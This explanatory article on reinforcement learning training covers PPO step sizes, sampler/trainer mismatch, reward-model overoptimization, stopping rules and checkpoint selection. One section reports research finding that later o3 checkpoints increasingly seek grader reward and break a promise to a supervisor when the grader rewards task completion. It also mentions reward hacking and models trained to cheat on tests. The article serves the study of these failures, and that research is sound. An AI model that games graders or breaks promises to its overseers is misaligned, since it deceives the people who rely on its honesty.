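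They compare PPO with a simple problem: bringing 50 numbers to zero by gradient descent on the sum of their squares, with random noise added to each gradient. For the noise they used and a step size $\eta$, the typical distance from the solution settles at

$$\sqrt{\frac{9\eta}{4(1-\eta)}}.$$

The distance from the solution is 4.5 for a step size of 0.9, 0.5 for 0.1 and 0.08 for 0.003. The numbers keep bouncing around the solution, so more steps don't bring them any closer. Averaging each gradient over four times as much data would halve the distance.

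To see whether PPO behaves the same way, the researchers trained one policy to control 512 different simulated robot bodies. They used a version of PPO that holds the policy near an average of its own earlier weights, and varied the average age of those weights from 8 to 4,096 updates. An older average restrains the policy more. With an age of 8, the success rate levelled off early, although gradients and policy changes stayed large. With an age of 4,096, the policy was still learning slowly when training ended at a billion steps. Tuning Adam's learning rate could not make up for an age that was too low.

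In the most convincing test, the researchers changed the restraint partway through training. When they raised the age from 16 to 256, a stalled policy immediately resumed learning and caught up with policies trained at 256 throughout. So neither lost plasticity nor inadequate data explains that plateau. When they lowered the age from 256 to 16, a good policy fell to the lower plateau. Oversized steps can therefore undo progress as well as stop it, though the quick recovery after the age was raised suggests that this damage is easier to repair than a typical late collapse.

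#### A million simulators

Running more copies of the environment in parallel helps because each batch contains more data, which reduces the noise, and because each round covers more experience, so the policy changes less per step of experience. Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the learning rate and the number of samples per gradient step unchanged and taking more gradient steps on each batch. An earlier project had used 98,304 samples per gradient step on five tasks with simulated robot hands and arms. Returning to 16,384 made PPO perform much better on all five.

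Their largest experiment used Kinetix, a set of randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles. The previous standard set-up ran 2,048 copies of the environment and stopped improving after about 5 billion steps. With more than a million copies on 128 graphics processors, the success rate kept rising up to a trillion steps and ended much higher. The benefit was greatest on the most complex puzzles, while about 65,000 copies were enough for the simplest. For practical reasons, this experiment departed from the recipe by taking 32 times as many gradient steps per batch, using 16 times as many samples in each step and quadrupling the learning rate.

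In Kinetix, the standard set-up's performance eventually declined. Noise of a constant size explains a plateau but not a lasting decline, so something else must have changed, such as the amount of noise or the network's ability to learn. The experiments also covered only tasks with frequent rewards. If rewards are rare, a policy may stall because it has never found them, and smaller steps won't fix that.

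The best step size also depends on how long training will last. In the robot experiments, longer runs needed more data for each unit of policy change, measured by KL divergence. Settings that perform best in a short comparison can therefore be wrong for a long run.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

A language model's updates can be wrong even when they are small, because the data may come from a slightly different policy than the update assumes. Most projects generate answers with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate training system, such as FSDP. Both use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make the results differ. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258.

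Write $\mu$ for the probabilities in the sampler and $\pi$ for those in the trainer. The update should average over answers drawn from $\pi$, but the answers come from $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. The difference is a bias, so collecting more answers doesn't remove it.

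A single token can make an update harmful. During the training of LongCat-Next, a model for text, images and audio, some tokens had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler but as low as 0.01 in the trainer. For the other tokens in the same answer, the two probabilities differed by only about 0.001 on average. At the extreme, the sampler produces such a token more than 40 times as often as the trained policy would. These tokens are often garbled, and the text that follows them is unreliable. If an answer containing one still earns a good reward, the update makes the token more likely, and more garbled text enters the next batch. This loop helps explain why entropy surged before reward fell in LongCat-Next's training.

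The gap can grow larger in longer answers. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the error in the gradient is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length. Tripling the length multiplies this limit by nine, although the actual error may grow more slowly.

The problem is also worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of the network's parts. A rounding difference can send the same token through different parts in the two systems. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in a model with about a trillion parameters, of which each token uses less than 3%.

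### Reweighting, filtering or slowing down

The standard correction multiplies each sample's contribution by its importance weight, $\rho = \pi/\mu$. The token with probability 0.4 under $\mu$ and 0.01 under $\pi$ gets a weight of 0.025, which offsets how often the sampler produces it. The correct weight for a whole answer is the product of its token weights, which quickly becomes extreme. If each of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 1.005, the answer's weight is 147; at 0.995 per token, it is 0.007. Engineers therefore limit the weights, which brings back some of the bias.

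| Remedy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truncating token weights | Lowers any weight above a limit to that limit | Prevented collapse (Zhang and colleagues); delayed it by a few steps (LongCat-Next) |
| Masking tokens, upper limit only | Ignores tokens with weights above the limit | Did not prevent collapse (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Masking tokens, upper and lower limits | Ignores tokens with weights outside a range | Stable training (Baidu) |
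| Masking whole answers | Ignores answers whose average token weight is outside a range | Entropy collapse (Baidu) |
| Filtering answers | Discards answers with unusually high entropy or a large gap on any token | Reward rose steadily (LongCat-Next) |
| Higher precision | Replaces BF16 with FP16, which rounds more finely | Collapsed much as before (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Reducing the learning rate | Starts halving it at a time set by a surge in answer length | Stable for two models (Zhang and colleagues) |

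The LongCat-Next example helps explain some of these differences. An upper limit of 2 does not change a token weight of 0.025. That token counts for little, but the garbled text after it keeps nearly its full weight. Averaging over the answer hides the problem, because if the other 999 tokens have a weight of 1, the geometric mean is 0.996. A filter that checks every token finds the bad one and discards the whole answer.

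Filtering has a drawback, because it changes which answers the model learns from. When Baidu masked whole answers, it removed many low-entropy ones, and early in training it saw what it calls entropy collapse, a sharp change in entropy in either direction. Masking individual tokens instead solved the problem. Longer answers also have more chances to contain one bad token, so LongCat-Next's filter may remove more of them.

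#### Is the mismatch fixed numerical noise?

Qi and colleagues proposed in 2025 that switching from BF16 to the more precise FP16 would make training more stable by reducing rounding error. In a February 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues instead argue that the mismatch between sampler and trainer grows out of the optimization itself. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 13,000 maths problems, validation accuracy collapsed at about step 300, just as the mismatch widened. Training in FP16 led to a similar collapse.

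With a learning rate ten times lower and everything else unchanged, the gap stayed small. Fixed rounding noise wouldn't depend on the learning rate, so this is good evidence that the course of training affects the mismatch. Longer answers automatically raise the measured gap, because Zhang and colleagues add up differences over the whole answer. But length alone doesn't explain the timing, since answers had already tripled in length at about step 100, long before the collapse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training moves the weights into regions where small rounding errors have large effects, but they haven't tested this.

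They also noticed that gradients grew during training, although the useful part of the gradient should shrink as the model fits its data. The extra size was probably noise. For an objective $J$ whose curvature is at most $L$, they show that the expected improvement from one plain gradient step is at least

$$\eta\Big(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2 + \eta(1-L\eta)\,\nabla J\cdot b - \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(\mathrm{Var}+\lVert b\rVert^2\big),$$

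where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $b$ is the bias in the gradient and $\mathrm{Var}$ is its noise. When $\eta$ is small, reducing it tenfold slows real progress about tenfold but cuts the last term, the damage from noise, a hundredfold. The middle term shrinks only tenfold. If the bias points against the true gradient and is larger than it, a lower learning rate just makes the policy get worse more slowly.

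A low learning rate from the start would waste time, so Zhang and colleagues use the surge in answer length to decide when to lower it. They halve the learning rate at a fixed interval, about 1.8 times the step at which the surge happens, until it reaches a tenth of its original value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the surge came at about step 110. Halving every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, while halving every 250 only delayed the collapse. For an 8-billion-parameter model, with a surge at about step 90, the best interval was 160 steps. Training on a quarter of the problems hardly changed when the collapse came, so the number of passes over the data was a poor guide to when to lower the learning rate.

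The researchers tested the factor of 1.8 on the same two models they got it from, so other models may need a different one. Lowering the learning rate reduces both the size of the updates and the mismatch, which makes it hard to tell which reduction prevents the collapse. Truncating the weights helped without changing the learning rate, which suggests that the mismatch does contribute. Adding the schedule to truncation raised validation accuracy further, which is a good reason to use both.

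## Why can the reward rise while the behaviour gets worse?

The reward is usually a proxy for what the trainers want, and optimizing it too far can make the behaviour worse by their standards while the reward still rises. Researchers call this overoptimization. It can happen even when the critic is accurate, the steps are small and the network is healthy. A better optimizer doesn't prevent it and may only cause it sooner.

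Language models are especially prone to this problem because people can't rate every answer produced during training. Developers instead collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. If people usually preferred the longer answer in those comparisons, the reward model may learn to score length itself. Training then keeps making answers longer, well after the extra length stops helping readers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions that optimized policies gave long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

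### A gold judge and its imitations

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this effect systematically. Others had often observed it, but tracing the whole curve with human ratings would have cost too much. So they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they used PPO to train a language model to raise the proxy's score, while the gold model scored the same answers without influencing training.

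They measured how far training had gone by the KL divergence between the current policy and the policy before training, and wrote $d$ for its square root. They also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no training: the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score $R$, set to 0 for the starting policy, followed a simple curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

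The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and that curve then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

Setting the slope of the reinforcement learning curve to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the true score is $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, chosen for illustration, the curve looks like this:

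| KL divergence from the start | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 0.70 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.74 (peak) |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.70 |
| 225 | 15.0 | 0.44 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0.00 |

The proxy's score keeps climbing throughout, eventually in rough proportion to $d$.

The shape of the curve around its peak doesn't depend on the constants. The policy has 95% of the peak gain at half the peak's divergence, and 92% at twice the peak's divergence. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. At that rate, a run that peaks at step 1,000 would keep 61% of its gain at step 2,000 and lose all of it by about step 2,700.

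### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$. This makes a big difference because the divergence at which the true score peaks depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. If $\beta$ in the example falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the peak moves from a divergence of 55 to about 245, and the best true score rises from 0.74 to 1.25. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence.

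Many projects subtract a penalty from the reward for divergence from the starting policy. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the policy diverged, but at any given divergence it raised the proxy score without changing the true score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. The proxy overstates the gain, but a higher proxy score still means higher true quality on average, so this kind of noise can't make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mainly from training that pushes answers outside the range the reward model learned from, where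 a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

The design leaves out errors in human judgment because it defines the gold model's scores as correct. Human judges can prefer an answer that only looks right, so a real project can overoptimize against its human labels as well as against the reward model trained on them.

### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the same problem occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper measures quality by GPT-4's judgments, and the curve used for reinforcement learning fits the results with half the typical error of a quadratic. Correcting the objective for answer length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse, so length can't be the whole explanation.

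Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the average true gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $pM$ is 1,000, the logarithm is 7.6, and allowing more divergence than that doesn't raise the limit. A thousand times as much data raises the logarithm to 14.5 and the limit on the gain by only 38%.

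The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The practical advice is to let the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. However, the experiments used best-of-$n$ and a direct reweighting of the policy's answers. PPO needs far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same progress, so the budget of 7.6 can't serve as a stopping point for a PPO run.

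### Why a rise turns into a fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of why improvement can reverse in tasks with a finite number of states and actions. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits less. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in it.

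Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the feasible region. The policy then moves along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true return.

An invented example shows how the reward can keep rising after the behaviour starts to get worse. Suppose a chatbot's behaviour varies only in how much it checks facts, $x$, and how much it flatters users, $y$, where $x$ can't exceed 1 and $y$ can't exceed 3. The proxy reward is $x + y$, and the real benefit to users is $3x - y$.

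| Stage of training | $x$ | $y$ | Proxy | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fact-checking reaches its limit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Flattery reaches its limit | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The proxy stayed the same throughout training. It mistakenly rewarded flattery from the start, but the gains from fact-checking outweighed the harm until fact-checking stopped improving.

The angle between the two directions is 63°. The first stretch must raise the true return whenever the angle is below 90° and the policy starts away from the faces. Each later turn risks lowering the true return, and the risk is smaller when the angle is small.

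Karwowski and colleagues sampled reward functions for small grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones, then mixed pairs of these functions to make proxies of varying accuracy. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. That percentage depends on how they generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real projects. They optimized the policies with value iteration, an exact method for small problems, which rules out PPO's other failures as the cause of the decline.

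### A stopping rule with a guarantee

The same geometry yields a rule for when to stop. For each stretch of training, divide the proxy's gain by the distance the policy has moved, and stop as soon as

$$\frac{J_{proxy}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{proxy}(\pi_i)}{\lVert q_{i+1} - q_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{proxy}\rVert.$$

Here $J_{proxy}$ is the expected proxy return, $q_i$ is the list of frequencies for policy $\pi_i$, and $R_{proxy}$ is the proxy's direction, restricted to changes that some policy can make. The angle $\theta$ is an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. For the chatbot, the proxy return rises by 1.41 per unit of distance before the turn and by 1 after it. With $\theta$ at 63°, the threshold is 1.26, so training stops at the turn, where the real benefit peaks.

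The guarantee requires a correct limit on the angle. With $\theta$ set to 30° in the chatbot example, the threshold is 0.71, and training continues until all the benefit is gone. An overcautious limit is safe but can forgo much of the available benefit. If users valued the supposed flattery as encouragement, making the real benefit $x + 3y$, the rule set for 63° would stop at a benefit of 4 when 10 was available.

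In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that it can leave the policy with less true reward than ignoring the problem would. Four runs in five would never have declined anyway, so this is a lot of reward to lose, and the rule makes sense only where a decline would be dangerous.

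The rule is hardly usable for language models as it stands. The states are all the partial texts a model could write, which are far too many to count visits to, and nobody knows the angle between a reward model and what people want. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive measure of true reward, such as expert judgement, but anyone who has such a measure can use it to evaluate the checkpoints directly.

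### Stopping after two falls

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes that direct route with a stopping rule for cloud companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared processors. The rule uses a separate evaluation, such as a benchmark, instead of the reward. When the evaluation score falls twice in a row, the rule ends the job, keeps the best checkpoint and frees the processors.

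They tested it on a simulated platform with 64 processors and 200 jobs. Most of the jobs were reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a policy trains against a reward model. The table covers only the RLHF jobs.

| Stopping rule | Declining runs caught | Healthy runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row (EvalStop) | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point in training | 100% | 64.5% |
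| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

EvalStop was right about 98.3% of the runs it ended, which were declining. It also reduced the share of computing time spent on jobs past their peak from 34.5% to 26.9%.

These numbers come from artificial training curves. Of the RLHF runs, 60% were designed to peak between 55% and 75% of the way through and then decline, while the rest kept rising apart from some noise. Real runs often level off, which is much harder for this rule to handle. If the true performance is flat and the evaluation noise is independent, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of falling in order, and the chance of at least one false alarm over six evaluations is 52%.

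A false alarm may not matter much. In Lee and colleagues' two maths runs, EvalStop with a test every 200 steps would have ended both the collapsing run and the stable one at step 800. Stopping the stable run would have lost nothing, since it never beat its earlier score in the remaining 400 steps. A false alarm does more harm when a run is still improving slowly and its evaluation is noisy.

The rule's timing also depends on how often someone evaluates. In the simulation, testing every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, every 15% saved about 10%, and every 30% saved less than 1%. The rule almost never fired when it required four falls instead of two, because a run that peaks at 60% of training has only two or three evaluations left.

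### Same score, different aim

An outside evaluation can catch overoptimization only if the score falls. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a change in why a model does a task well, which may leave every score unchanged. A model can do a task well because that is what the user or developer wants, or because it expects the grader, the process that scores its output, to reward it. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

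They call the second disposition reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points. The program hacks its reward without any concept of a grader. Conversely, a model that refrains from cheating only because a grader might notice is reward-seeking but isn't hacking.

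To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour follows. They take two copies of a checkpoint and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader favours a compact way of writing lists in code and users favour explicit loops. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. For a feature $f$, such as the compact style, the grader gap is

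$$\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader favours it} \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader opposes it}.$$

In both copies, the other party wants the opposite of what the grader wants. Otherwise, a model might adopt the grader's style because it infers that users would like it too. Early tests had this problem.

The researchers applied the method to several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over three features of coding style and 14 sets of tasks, the gap trended upwards from early to late checkpoints, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented EU law. This is the best evidence against the alternative explanation that later checkpoints simply absorb documents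 better.

In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. Each figure below is based on about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
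|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the honesty-rewarding version, broken promises fell from 24% to 9% during training, so someone who tested only that version would conclude that the model had become more honest. Results from the other version suggest the opposite. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have revealed much either, because the two checkpoints mentioned graders about equally often, in 30–32% of transcripts on the researchers' tests for reward-seeking.

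The measure also passed a check on models whose behaviour was already known. The average gap was 86 points in an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the unmodified version. The change was much smaller in a second cheating model, which had a weaker tendency to hack.

The growth in o3's gap comes from one run of one model. The first replication attempt, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 result is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can have this effect, but not that it usually does.

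### How an unrewarded trait spreads

Reasoning about the grader can become more common without being rewarded directly, as long as it correlates with success. Suppose 10% of a model's answers come from such reasoning and succeed 60% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training reweights the answers in proportion to their reward, the share that comes from reasoning about the grader rises to 11.8% after one round, 41% after ten and 81% after twenty.

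The rise in one round equals the covariance between trait and reward, divided by the average reward:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, z)}{\bar R},$$

where $z$ is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 otherwise. In the example this is 0.009/0.51, or 1.8 percentage points. The formula is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to track inherited traits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the idea on a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany quality spread, and one that tended to accompany poor quality died out. A trait that no action displayed could do neither.

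Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so developers can look for the one responsible and act on it instead of suppressing the trait afterwards. The researchers checked it against several reinforcement learning set-ups.

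Varied training tasks may favour reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader wants. A trick that works in a single task is reinforced only there, while reward-seeking can be reinforced in all of them. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. This is a hypothesis from a simplified calculation, but if it is right, training on a wider range of situations, the usual remedy for a flawed proxy, could encourage reward-seeking.

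Checkpoints from one run can therefore differ in what they pursue as well as in how skilled they are. A late checkpoint may beat an early one on a benchmark because it is more capable, because it is better at finding out what the benchmark rewards, or both, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a shorter account of the o3 experiments, recommends auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training. The method is practical for a handful of candidates, because each comparison requires only briefly training two copies of a checkpoint, on about 20 million tokens each.

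## Which checkpoint do people keep, and is it the best one?

Most projects keep either the last checkpoint or the one with the highest score. The highest-scoring checkpoint depends in turn on which episodes supply the score. Echevarrieta and colleagues reviewed open-source reinforcement learning libraries and found three rules in use:

| Rule | How it works | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|
| Last policy | Keeps the policy that the final update produced | Stable-Baselines3, by default |
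| Best by training episodes | Averages the most recent training episodes and keeps the policy that was current when the average peaked | Sample Factory, RL Games |
| Best by separate evaluation | Runs the current policy on extra episodes at regular intervals and keeps the best scorer | Stable-Baselines3, as an option |

Stable-Baselines3 returns the last policy because its designers wanted users to be able to resume training from it. Users often don't check which rule their library applies. Even those who turn on separate evaluation may test only a small share of the policies. The default is five episodes every 10,000 steps, which in the tasks below meant one test every 5 to 20 policy updates.

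### Seven control tasks

Echevarrieta and colleagues compared the policy each rule chose with the best policy from the same run, to see how much worse it was. They trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 random seeds per task and published settings that had already been tuned. They estimated every policy's true return from the 500 starting states mentioned earlier, and used different starting states for the separate evaluations.

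In symbols, the measure of degradation introduced earlier is

$$\delta = \frac{f(\text{best}) - f(\text{current})}{f(\text{best}) - \min\big(f(\text{current}),\, \text{average}\big)},$$

where $f$ is a policy's true return, and both the best and the average are taken over the run so far. The medians were:

| Task | Median degradation |
|---|---|
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 0.02 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.10 |
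| Swimmer | 0.12 |
| Hopper | 0.23 |
| Ant | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.32 |
| Walker2d | 0.44 |

Median degradation was generally higher in the more complex simulations. But the medians cover whole runs, including the early stage, when returns were still fluctuating near their starting level. Degradation in Walker2d and Ant was closest to 1 during that stage, so a high median is not evidence of a late collapse.

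The researchers then compared the rules in pairs at every point in training. The table gives the share of untied comparisons that the first rule won. Low degradation means below 0.25 and high means 0.75 or more.

| Comparison | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation beats last policy | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Separate evaluation beats training episodes | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Training episodes beat last policy | 44% | 61% | 80% |

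The 100% is expected, because high degradation means by definition that the last policy is far below the peak, so any rule that keeps a policy near the peak will beat it. The low-degradation column is more informative. While policies were still improving, separate evaluation beat the last policy only 56% of the time, since the newest policy was often the best and the latest test might have missed it. After returns levelled off, separate evaluation won 81% of the time.

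A win also doesn't show how much return was at stake. For that, the researchers used selection accuracy:

$$\alpha = \frac{f(\text{chosen}) - f(\text{worst})}{f(\text{best}) - f(\text{worst})}.$$

If the worst policy in a run earns 0, the best 4,000 and the chosen one 3,200, accuracy is 0.8. For separate evaluation, "best" includes policies that the run would have reached if the time spent on testing had gone into training, so accuracy accounts for the training time lost to testing. Dividing each task's runs into an early, a learning and a settled stage gave 21 cases. Median accuracy was at least 0.75 in all 21 for separate evaluation, and in 20 for the last policy. Keeping the last policy therefore usually meant a modest loss in these tasks, though occasional runs may have ended badly without affecting the median.

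Separate evaluation is the best of the three rules on this evidence, but the evidence comes from one algorithm. The normalized scores don't show whether the lost return matters in practice, for example whether the robot falls over or just walks slightly slower. All the tests used the training environment, so they can't show whether the chosen policies were fragile.

### Why training episodes are a poor guide

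Training episodes are plentiful, and using them to score checkpoints requires no extra evaluation runs. The main problem is that an average over recent episodes mixes several policies. Suppose each round of PPO completes 10 episodes and the rule averages the last 50. If the true returns in successive rounds are 2,000, 2,400, 3,000, 2,800, 2,700, 2,600, 2,500 and 2,400, the average peaks in the seventh round, at 2,720. The rule therefore keeps the seventh policy, which has a true return of 2,500, instead of the third, which has a true return of 3,000.

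A shorter window reduces the lag but makes the average noisier. Three other problems remain at any window length. Policies face different starting states, so some get easier episodes than others. The actions include the randomness that PPO uses to explore, which the separate evaluations left out. And PPO has used the same episodes to update the policy, so the score and the update can share the same errors. In plots of individual runs, the training average was smoother than the true return, often kept rising when the true return didn't, and showed drops late or only faintly.

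The separate evaluations avoided these problems with very little data. Every evaluation in a run used the same five starting states, and the researchers limited the total resources for testing to about 20% of those used for training. Rankings based on five starting states had an average correlation of 0.84 to 0.98 with rankings based on 500, depending on the task. These correlations cover whole runs, from very poor policies to good ones, but it is harder to tell apart two policies near the peak.

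With a fixed budget, testing each policy on more episodes made the choice worse, because fewer policies were tested and good ones were missed. This favours testing many policies roughly over testing a few carefully for finding a good checkpoint. But the chosen checkpoint's score is then a bad measure of how good it is, since the highest of many rough scores is usually too high.

The comparison probably favors separate evaluation slightly. The researchers chose the settings for both score-based rules by their accuracy on the same tasks, but they tried 24 combinations for separate evaluation and only six window lengths for training episodes. Better tuning would hardly have helped the training average, though, because its accuracy barely changed with the window length.

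### Keeping the policy with the best worst episode

A policy with a good average score can still do very badly in occasional episodes. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TD7, a control algorithm that scores a policy by its worst episode instead. The paper also reports that large drops in performance were common in TD3, the algorithm TD7 builds on. Late in training, about 30% of TD3's evaluations were followed, within the next ten, by one at least 50% worse.

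Algorithms that learn from a replay buffer normally update the policy after every step, so the policy changes during each episode. TD7 also uses a replay buffer, but it holds the policy fixed for up to 20 training episodes and then makes all the postponed updates at once. If the lowest of the 20 returns is higher than the stored checkpoint's lowest return, the new policy replaces the checkpoint. If any episode's return is below the checkpoint's lowest, the assessment ends early and training resumes, so bad policies use up little time.

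For the first 750,000 steps, TD7 assesses each policy on one episode, because holding the policy fixed for longer slows early learning. When it switches to 20 episodes, it multiplies the stored score by 0.9, since a score from a single episode may be high by luck.

The rule favours consistency over a high average. Suppose one walking policy earns 4,000 points in 95% of episodes but falls in the other 5% and earns 500, while another always earns 3,500. The first has the higher average, 3,825, but it has a 64% chance of falling at least once in 20 episodes. If it falls, the rule selects the second policy.

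That protection weakens as training produces more candidates. If five policies in a row each fall in 5% of episodes, there is an 89% chance that at least one gets through 20 episodes without a fall. That policy's stored score is then 4,000, and the steady policy can't replace it.

Fujimoto and colleagues also tried the mean of 20 episodes, and a version of TD7 without checkpoints. Average returns after 5 million steps, over 10 seeds, were:

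| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of up to 20 episodes | 18,165 | 4,075 | 7,397 | 10,133 | 10,281 |
| Mean of 20 episodes | 18,137 | 4,061 | 7,347 | 9,866 | 9,850 |
| No checkpoints | 18,328 | 3,851 | 6,519 | 10,388 | 9,521 |

The differences between the minimum and the mean are within the margin of error. Checkpoints clearly raised the average only on Walker2d, and even there some of the gain could come from postponing the updates. This table is a weak test of the minimum rule, though, because the rule isn't meant to improve average return. The rule's more certain advantage is that it can reject a policy after one bad episode.

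### Grading a language model on its hardest questions

For a language model, separate evaluation means generating thousands of long answers for every checkpoint. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) proposes a rule that needs only the training logs. It scores a checkpoint by its rewards on the questions the model was least certain about.

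They measure the uncertainty of an answer $a$ with $T$ tokens to a question $s$ by

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a^t \mid a^{<t}, s),$$

which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens it wrote. The method averages this over the eight answers to each question, ranks all the questions from the last 100 training steps, and takes the most uncertain few percent. The checkpoint's score is the average reward on those questions. With eight questions per step and a cut-off of 3%, that is 24 questions out of 800.

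The reasoning is that nearly every checkpoint solves the easy questions, so rewards on them do little to show which one is better. The rule favours checkpoints that are often right even when they are unsure.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their rule for choosing checkpoints on three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. They trained each model with GRPO on three sets of maths problems, saved ten checkpoints per run, and tested the chosen checkpoints on four benchmarks. Their rule was best or tied for best in 20 of the 36 comparisons, against 7 for keeping the last checkpoint. Choosing by separate evaluation was clearly best on the control tasks, but it won none of the 12 comparisons for models trained on one of the problem sets.

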